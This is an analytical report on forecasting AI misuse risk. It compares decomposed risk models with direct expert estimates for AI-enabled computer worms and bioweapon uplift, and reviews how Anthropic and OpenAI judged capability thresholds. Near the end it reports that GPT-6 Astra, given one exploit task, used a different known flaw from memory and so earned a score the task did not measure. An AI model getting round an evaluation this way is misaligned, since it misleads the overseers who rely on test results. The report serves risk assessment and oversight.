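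The attacker's decision is a particularly difficult step to estimate. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people to forecast three decisions by public figures, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first estimated the chance that she would call one. They then estimated the lowest chance of success she would accept and her actual chance of success. Participants who put her actual chance above that minimum should, to be consistent, have thought she was more likely than not to call the election.

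About 30% of the direct forecasts conflicted with the same person's answers about the parts, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Participants resolved few of these conflicts when they could revise their forecasts. A conflict shows that at least one of a person's answers is wrong, but not which one, so it isn't evidence for either method.

None of this research tested estimates of harm from AI. *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), for example, used quantities of the kind found in an almanac. The yearly damage from a future AI model is extreme and uncertain, which favours decomposition. But almanac quantities don't change when someone finds a profitable way to exploit them, so we can't use these experiments to answer Roger's objection about reactions.

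### GovAI's survey on computer worms

Halstead and Righetti's 2026 report for GovAI is unusually useful because it includes both kinds of question about the same threat. It covers worms (malicious software that spreads between computers by itself) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. Two such worms appeared in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

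The researchers ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters responded again, but only four experts did. The experts were people the researchers could reach easily, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

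Respondents first read a 16-page version of an earlier draft. It left out the researchers' own probabilities to avoid anchoring, but it presumably explained why they thought the main obstacle to building such a worm was obtaining powerful tools for breaking into widely used software. Respondents agreed, but the explanation they had all read may have influenced them.

The survey then asked them to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI allows a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop these tools in three months of full-time effort. They also had to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Respondents typically expected AI to reach this level of capability around 2030.

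#### The step-by-step estimate

The risk model sorts attackers into five classes based on RAND's five tiers. For each class, respondents estimated capability, the chance that an attacker could build and release such a worm within a year, and willingness, the chance that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able. The researchers supplied the damages themselves, with a range of $1 billion to $150 billion. The formula is

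*expected damage = (1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × damages*

*pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that class *i* launches a major worm that year, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the classes. This product is the chance that no class attacks, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack.

Take an invented case with two classes and $10 billion in damages. States have a 50% chance of being able to build the worm and a 5% chance of being willing to release it, so their *p* is 0.025. Individual hackers have only a 1% chance of being able but a 90% chance of being willing, so theirs is 0.009. Expected damage is

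*(1 − 0.975 × 0.991) × $10 billion ≈ $0.34 billion*

If AI raises the hackers' capability to 25%, their *p* becomes 0.225 and expected damage becomes

*(1 − 0.975 × 0.775) × $10 billion ≈ $2.44 billion*

The marginal risk is therefore about $2.1 billion a year, all of it from people who were already willing to attack but unable to.

The formula covers only the first major worm of the year. A first attack might encourage copycats or prompt companies to improve their security, and the researchers found these effects too difficult to model. Their calculation of marginal risk also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. Roger thought step-by-step models would omit reactions like these.

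#### The direct estimates

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the total expected damage from all data-damaging worms that year. The medians were as follows, with the two baseline probabilities worked out from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report:

| Question | Group | Without further AI progress | With the imagined test result |
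|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Total expected damage from worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

By both measures, respondents thought the imagined AI would make the risk roughly three to five times as large. The step-by-step model gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The top of each 90% range was ten to a hundred times the bottom.

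The direct estimates of probability fit that result fairly well. Halstead and Righetti assumed that a worm of this size would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. They calculated baseline damages of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' answers and about $1 billion from the superforecasters'. If those damages rose in proportion to the probabilities, AI would add about $6 billion a year according to the experts and $2 billion according to the superforecasters.

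The direct estimates of total damage imply that AI would add $52 billion or $23 billion, and even their baselines are six to ten times those calculated from the same groups' probabilities. The totals include smaller worms and any that follow the first, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the harm. Worms have also caused only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009, so Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline totals implausible and give them less weight.

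The way the survey collected the totals may explain part of the gap. Respondents gave probabilities for several ranges of damage, the highest being $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and the researchers calculated an expected value from them. The median superforecaster gave the top range a 0.1% chance. If damage in that range averaged $3 trillion, this would add $3 billion to the expected total, about three times the historical yearly average for all worms. Few people can say whether the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it looked wrong, but they may have been reluctant to replace a figure they had been shown.

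Still, discounting these answers could mean missing a flaw in the risk model. Halstead and Righetti say that one purpose of direct estimates is to show when experts disagree with the model's structure. The high totals might be a mistake, or respondents might have expected a chain of attacks that the formula leaves out. Two major worms since 2009 are too few to rule out the second explanation. Discussion might have shown the researchers which explanation was right, but the survey gave respondents no chance to discuss their answers with each other or with the researchers.

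#### Similar totals for different reasons

The answers about individual steps show a disagreement that doesn't appear in the totals. This table shows the product of the published medians for the baseline, with the two parts of capability (developing the break-in tools and doing everything else) combined. It is only a rough guide, because the researchers' simulation also included the spread of answers.

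| Attackers | Group | Able | Willing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of ten experienced hackers, such as criminal groups | Experts | 0.05% | 60% | 0.03% |
| | Superforecasters | 12.5% | 90% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | Experts | 15% | 57% | 8% |
| | Superforecasters | 67% | 18% | 12% |
| The most capable states | Experts | 92% | 35% | 32% |
| | Superforecasters | 94% | 5% | 5% |

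With these figures, the formula gives a 38% chance of a major worm each year for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. The results are fairly close, but most of the risk in the experts' estimate comes from the most capable states, while the superforecasters' comes mainly from criminal groups and smaller states. The experts' view would make deterring major powers a priority, which would do little about the risk that worried the superforecasters. A survey that asked only about the total would not have revealed this difference, which supports Krys's argument that narrow questions show where the risk comes from.

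The researchers themselves thought criminal groups and states were very unlikely to be willing to release such a worm, putting the chance at 3% or 4% for each. Their median estimates give a yearly chance of only about 4%. Respondents also disagreed within each group. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to develop the necessary tools, while several others put it above 50%.

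The comparison between the two methods has a serious weakness because the direct estimates come from the first wave and the published estimates of capability and willingness come from the second, when only four experts answered. Between the waves, Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Any difference between the step-by-step and direct results could therefore reflect different people or newer information, as well as the method. In a cleaner test, the same people would answer both kinds of question in the same wave, with half of them answering the direct question first.

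### When the steps aren't independent

Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the chance that both happen only if the events are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. Attackers' abilities to complete different steps often aren't independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attackers can complete each one. About 3% of attackers complete the whole attack if the steps are independent, but 50% do if the same skilled half completes every step.

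GovAI's survey has a milder version of this problem. Superforecasters gave an individual professional hacker a 0.5% chance of being able to develop the break-in tools, and a 7% chance of being able to do the rest if someone else supplied them. Multiplying gives 0.035%. But a hacker who could do the hardest part alone would probably be good at the other parts too. If she could certainly do them, the answer would be 0.5%, about 14 times as high. This link between the skills weakens once an AI model does the hardest part, because hackers without exceptional ability can then get past it. Multiplying may therefore be more accurate with AI than for the baseline without it.

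Capability and willingness can also be linked. In the invented case with AI, hackers have a 25% chance of being able to attack and a 90% chance of being willing. If these are independent, the chance of both is 22.5%, but it could be as low as 15%, if the two coincide as rarely as possible, or as high as 25%, if hackers are always willing when they are able. For states, the chance of both could be between zero and 5%. Expected damage then ranges from $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion, compared with $2.44 billion under independence. A link between attacks by hackers and attacks by states matters less. If states attacked only in years when hackers did, expected damage would be $2.25 billion, and if the two never attacked in the same year, it would be $2.5 billion.

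The decision model that Gomez and colleagues used suggests why willingness to attack might rise with capability. In it, an adversary acts when his chance of success exceeds the lowest chance he would accept. A group that needs a 30% chance won't attack at 20% but will at 40%, so a modest improvement in its tools could take its willingness from zero to certainty. A formula that holds willingness fixed would show the risk only doubling. Analysts can therefore build some of an adversary's reactions into a step-by-step model if they anticipate them.

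A much larger problem is that GovAI's model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. In the invented case, a capability of 25% then means a 25% chance that every hacker can build the worm and a 75% chance that none can. But in the imagined test, a quarter of hackers succeed at the hardest part and the rest fail. Suppose that whenever any hackers are willing to attack, 20 of them are, and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to build the worm. The chance that at least one can is then 99.7%. Expected damage rises from $2.44 billion to about $9 billion, and marginal risk rises from $2.1 billion to about $7 billion, even after applying the same correction to the baseline.

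Real hackers' chances probably lie in between, since a security update that stops one hacker may stop many others. Halstead and Righetti now think it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

SaferAI's models also treat their factors as independent. Krys said that the researchers could link them with copulas, which are functions that describe how uncertain quantities depend on each other. But experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might be worse than leaving the links out. For the steps of an attack, it is simpler to ask experts how likely the attacker is to complete each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Researchers can then multiply the answers without assuming that the steps are independent. This doesn't help if the same expert is too pessimistic at every step.

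### Asking both questions

Krys said that SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to check its step-by-step models, but that experts' time and fees had prevented it so far. Experts who see the product of their estimates for each step may anchor on it, so they could privately estimate the total first, then work through the steps, and finally revise the total. Anyone whose total still differed from the product would explain what the formula had missed.

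In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), the instructions for AI forecasters follow part of this plan. One forecaster splits a question into up to five smaller ones. Others answer those without knowing the main question, so they can't adjust their answers to fit a total they already have in mind. The first forecaster then forecasts the main question directly, using the smaller answers as additional evidence instead of multiplying them.

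This arrangement gives Roger the overall judgement he wanted and keeps the record of reasoning that Krys valued. It takes more work than either method alone, so it makes most sense where the two methods are likely to give different estimates. In GovAI's survey, the most useful follow-up would have been to show the experts that their answers implied baseline damages of both $2.4 billion and $15 billion a year, and ask which figure they believed.

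## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

Researchers can judge a forecast's accuracy only by comparing it with an outcome, so even if GovAI had asked its experts which of their two baselines they believed, the answers would not have shown whether they were right. Only some forecasts about misuse have an outcome to compare. Researchers can check whether a model reached a certain score by a certain date, or how many successes a trial produced. Nobody can yet check a forecast of the yearly chance of catastrophe, which is often the figure decision-makers most want.

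According to GovAI, experts who answered a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether the attack happened depends on whether those count. Either way, a single outcome could not have refuted a forecast of 50%.

Very small probabilities are even harder to check because decades without an attack would be only weak evidence for a low estimate over a much higher one. GovAI cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that comparing forecasts of events like bioterrorism with the past reveals little about how good the forecasts are.

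### The 2025 biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) mainly reports estimates of the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic. The Institute calls it the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. Its 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. About 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The other 22 participants were generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. All participants answered in the months before April 2025.

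Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if tests in early 2026 showed a model matching the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other assumptions raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

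The experts' estimates also implied that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Releasing a capable model for anyone to download would not meet the condition that weights stay private.

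The experts' median estimate was lower for a model that lets half of non-experts make a virus (1.25%) than for one that answers troubleshooting questions well (1.5%), even though the first seems far more dangerous. They could have had a reason for this, for example if they thought a model that good at troubleshooting would also help trained scientists. But they may have multiplied their baseline by four or five for any alarming result, without working out how alarming each one was. If so, the rise to 1.5% is weak evidence of how much risk the troubleshooting result implies.

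The medians also hide wide disagreement. The 95% confidence intervals in the Institute's chart show how precisely the study estimated each median, not how much the experts disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues reported the spread for a later Institute survey of 77 people, which asked almost the same question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 200, so a fivefold increase is small compared with the respondents' disagreement about the starting point.

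Most participants in the 2025 study thought that no model would match the top virology team until after 2030, but in April 2025 the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The Institute thinks models have probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The later survey took place after o3's result had met the condition experts attached to their 1.5% estimate of the yearly risk, but its median was still 0.3%. The two samples were different, and some respondents may not have heard about o3 or may have counted on the safeguards that companies added in 2025. The result may also have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it. People can be wrong about how a surprising test result would change their beliefs.

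### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The later survey was mainly about Active Site's laboratory trial, which compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Before the results were known to them, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were:

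| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Only nine of the 153 novices succeeded, so luck could have changed the results noticeably. The underlying success rate could plausibly have been from about 3% to 15% in the internet-only group and from 2% to 13% in the model group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is therefore compatible with the trial, but the 27% forecast for the model group is clearly too high. Even the superforecasters' 16% is slightly above the range. The virologists' forecasts were far too high for both groups.

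Forecasting how many novices will succeed is different from forecasting uplift, however. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply that models would double it. The trial's ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were closer by this measure, even though they had badly overestimated how many people would succeed. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, since they expected a gain of 8 points and the virologists expected 10. The trial's confidence interval is wide enough to include both groups' forecasts of uplift, so it can't show which group understood uplift better.

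The evidence that superforecasters were better at predicting success rates is also weak. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the experts and got p-values of 0.239 for the model group and 0.727 for the internet-only group. When they compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.065 and 0.179. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups forecast alike, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

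Parry and colleagues nevertheless call the order of the groups robust, based on a bootstrap analysis, which draws many new samples from the existing respondents and recalculates the medians for each. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. But this order shows only who gave lower forecasts, and lower forecasts were more accurate only because this trial had few successes. If a third of the novices had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters.

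The virologists may have been too optimistic because the novices they usually see have a supervisor, whereas Active Site's participants worked alone and without protocols. The trial's planners expected even more successes in the model group than the virologists did, so knowing the design in detail did not prevent this mistake.

#### What the results did to estimates of risk

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents took a second survey after learning the trial's results. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six respondents lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as misuse.

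Respondents also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models, in which the internet-only group's success rate stayed at 5%. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The risk would therefore roughly double with a fivefold increase in novices' success and roughly quadruple with a tenfold increase, which fits a rule that about a third of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. It makes sense that much of the risk wouldn't change, because accidents in professional laboratories and attacks by trained scientists don't depend on what novices can do.

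The second survey's estimates of risk were much closer together than the first's. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to respondents seeing each other's forecasts. As in a Delphi panel, agreement among respondents doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate.

Respondents may also have reacted too strongly to one trial. Their median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of the model group would succeed, and the middle half of forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%. These are each person's central forecasts, so someone who answered 7% could still have been very unsure. But the first trial couldn't distinguish a true success rate of 3% from one of 12%, and models have improved a great deal since. If most respondents took the published result and added a point or two, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the trial itself.

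### Worm dates and cybercrime losses

Fewer cybersecurity forecasts can be scored so far. In the survey on computer worms, respondents predicted when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful break-in tools that a major worm needs. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti collected these answers between July 2025 and January 2026, when models were good at finding software flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. Claude Mythos was then much better at the second skill, and Halstead and Righetti now say that both dates appear conservative.

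They don't think the threshold has been met, however, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They haven't studied its abilities in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version would be good enough. The date therefore depends on what developers release as well as on what models can do. Researchers settled the virology forecast by testing a model, but showing that a quarter of human hackers could succeed would take a study in which they worked full time for three months. These dates could therefore look wrong for years before anyone can prove it.

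The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has made forecasts about cybercrime that will be easier to check. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, AI experts forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, an average of about 27% a year. The table compares the median forecasts, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with the losses that would result if growth continued at that rate.

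| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | If past growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The losses that experts forecast for 2031 under rapid AI progress are lower than they would be if the recent trend continued. The experts evidently expect growth in cybercrime to slow even if AI improves quickly, though they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in that case. They may be right, since three years of growth is a short record and losses can't double every three years indefinitely. But the forecast is lower than the phrase "rapid progress" suggests, and the next few FBI reports will start to show whether it was too low.

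Even a perfect forecast of these losses would provide little evidence about marginal risk, because loss totals have the same attribution problem as incident reports. The panel's estimate of the harm from faster AI progress is the $24 billion difference between its two forecasts for 2031. AI progress will follow only one path, so researchers can check only one of those forecasts and cannot observe the difference.

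The same survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert forecast was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts cover all AI-related causes, not only misuse, and predicting FBI figures accurately would do almost nothing to confirm them.

### Faster scores, less practical help

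Results so far suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI test scores will rise but overestimate how much practical help the high-scoring models will provide. There is more evidence for the first error. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on three language-model benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

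The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why the participants underestimated AI.

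Forecasts of dates, however, can make experts seem to underestimate the pace of progress more than they do. If an expert predicts that a capability will arrive in 2031, an earlier arrival would show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can tell that it was too early until 2031 has passed. The first of these forecasts to be resolved will therefore nearly always be ones that were too late. The virology forecast and the worm dates both have this problem. The tournament's benchmark questions are better evidence because they asked about scores at a fixed time, so they could have revealed errors in either direction.

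The claim that experts overestimate how much practical help models give rests mainly on one trial. Seventy-seven people made forecasts, but all were about that trial's result, so if something unusual about the tasks made novices fail, every optimistic forecaster was wrong for the same reason. The trial also took place in a physical laboratory. Forecasters might not have overestimated how much models helped in the study of digital biology tasks described earlier, where models made novices about four times as accurate.

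Forecasters in other fields also commonly overestimate how much something will help. *Forecasting Social Science* examined 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. It found that forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, although their average forecasts were still good at predicting how large each effect would be. Experts on AI and biology may therefore share a common tendency to expect experiments to work. In that case, an analyst could reduce their forecasts of uplift somewhat without concluding that the experts misunderstand AI.

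There are few trial results to check forecasts against because trials are slow. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, a researcher who worked on Active Site's trial writes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Developers can run a benchmark on every new model, so researchers learn much more about the accuracy of forecasts of benchmark scores than about forecasts of practical help.

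If both errors are real, they won't cancel out. Suppose a panel expects a model to reach some threshold in 2031 and triple novices' chance of success, but one reaches it in 2025 and raises their chance by only a third. The panel would underestimate the risk from 2025 to 2030 and overestimate it from 2031. Its average error would depend on the end date chosen for the comparison.

### Experts compared with superforecasters

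Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the tournament's four AI questions, giving the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Superforecasters were more accurate about Active Site's trial, at least on how many novices would succeed. They expected less to happen in both cases, and this habit could explain why they did worse when AI progressed quickly and better when novices did badly.

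Superforecasters don't always give later dates or lower probabilities than experts. They gave the earlier date for the worm tools, and in the 2026 panel their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. Still, it would be a mistake to choose forecasters for a panel because of their record on questions where one group's usual caution happened to make its forecasts more accurate.

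Across all 38 resolved tournament questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between groups.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Experts are most useful on questions where something unusual happens, and there were too few of those to measure their advantage well. The median forecasts did somewhat better than assuming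 no change, but not better than continuing the trend.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, ranks human domain experts highest for validity in turning test results into risk estimates, and treats professional forecasters as a partial substitute. Forecasting results so far neither confirm nor refute that ranking, because hardly any of the resolved questions were about what a test result implies for a real attacker. Forecasting competitions haven't filled this gap. ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, doesn't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk, according to the workshop report.

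### Does accuracy on trials carry over to catastrophes?

Domain experts and superforecasters disagree more about catastrophes than their similar records would suggest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives their forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The experts put the chance at 1.22% by the end of 2030 and 8% by 2050, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25% and 1.5%. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. If 2030 ends without such a pandemic, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, because their forecast made that outcome just 1.01 times as likely as the experts' forecast did. For 2050, the ratio is 1.07.

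The outcomes can't settle the disagreement, and forecasters' accuracy scores on other questions can't be used to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe. The Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones.

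Active Site's trial provides similar evidence. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 respondents who forecast the trial best, judged on 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Before learning the results, this group had a median estimate of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of the group's estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range much wider than the gap between the two medians.

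Defenders of track records can reasonably argue that good forecasting is partly a general skill, which should help someone predict both an attack and the result of a trial. A near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates doesn't refute this, because it shows only that accurate forecasters don't share one view of the risk. Their estimates could still be closer to the truth on average, though nobody can measure that yet.

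However, a laboratory trial measures only one of the factors that determine the risk. Two people could predict its result perfectly and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how many novices would ever attempt an attack, and their accuracy on such trials can't show which of them is right.

Trials can still improve estimates of catastrophe by giving forecasters better information. An expert who worries mainly about untrained people using chatbots should lower her estimate considerably after Active Site's result, while one who worries about government laboratories has little reason to change his. The 30 respondents who didn't change their estimates may therefore have been consistent. Active Site wanted respondents to record in advance how different results would affect their estimates, which makes it possible to check whether they then changed them as they had said they would. This tests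 only whether a person's answers are consistent, but it takes months, whereas testing the estimates directly would take centuries.

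## How do developers and regulators use the two kinds of evidence?

Developers can't wait decades to learn whether a forecast of catastrophe was right before they release a model. Most decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold instead of estimating harm. A capability threshold is a description in the company's safety policy of something dangerous a model might be able to do, and crossing it commits the company to stronger safeguards.

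The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the industry body's members, describes three kinds of threshold a company could use. The first is based on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The second is based on the probability and severity of harm, which is what matters but is very hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two.

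Most cyber thresholds concern models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that carry out whole attacks without human help. They often do not define how much help is enough to meet the threshold. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" and Google DeepMind's to "sufficient uplift", and the Forum accepts that developers have to judge how much that is. One of Meta's thresholds is easier to test because it describes an automated takeover of a corporate-scale network with protections such as fully patched software. But the Forum also found little agreement about what counts as good security practice.

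### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

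Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold. It states in its summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed sections it says only that the model "may" have crossed the threshold and that full confidence is difficult. This uncertainty did not affect the safeguards, because Anthropic already applied the CB-1 protections to earlier, weaker models. Anthropic says that once those protections are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort, but outsiders may learn less about the models most likely to be dangerous.

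The evidence on CB-2 was mixed:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences, compared with 57 skilled people | Average above the 75th percentile, and one run beat the best person at prediction |
| Predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell will assemble | Beat an existing protein model, the mark Anthropic had set |
| Planning exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Graders couldn't reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
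| Biology experts' ratings of uplift | Median of 2 out of 4 |
| Chemistry experts' ratings of uplift | Two rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 |

Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, although it might seem to have on the automated tests alone. The decision rested mainly on reports from people who had worked with the model. It rarely offered ideas they lacked, and it built on weak plans instead of challenging them. It sometimes misreported published findings, and it presented guesses as firm figures, some of them wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model can't replace an expert if a team still needs one to catch these mistakes.

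That is a good argument, although the crop exercise counts against it somewhat. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agree that generalists using the model largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. This result doesn't meet the CB-2 definition, because the specialists weren't world leaders and the task was defensive, but the exercise was the most direct test of whether the model could replace a specialist. The red-teamers also generally used an earlier version without the usual refusal training. Anthropic suspects this version had worse weaknesses than the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

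*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. It also questions whether the RNA test drew out the model's best performance. People had two to three hours, worth about $300 to $750 at the wages the review assumes, while the model had a token budget of about $50. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

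The hardest step for readers to check is how Anthropic got from the experts' feedback to its verdict. Anthropic published a chart of the individual ratings and the rubric behind them, which is more than many developers do. It didn't explain why one chemist gave a 0, or say how many high ratings would have changed the verdict. No expert has yet given a model the top rating of 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and readers don't know whether one such rating would be enough to change the verdict.

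The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and is now about replacing world-leading specialists, a change Anthropic describes as a clarification. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but didn't cross CB-2. Under the older wording, that finding might well have counted as crossing it. Anthropic did give Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models, so the verdict mattered less for users than for anyone comparing Anthropic's claims over time.

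### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the policy requires safeguards at this level even during development, and that it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

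OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, citing several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On September 1, after more tests, it named Astra its first Critical model. By acting before it had a firm conclusion, OpenAI gained about three and a half weeks of protection.

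OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a good reason not to rely on the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different, publicly known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore also had its own security experts supervise longer tests on widely used software. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but not give Astra ideas.

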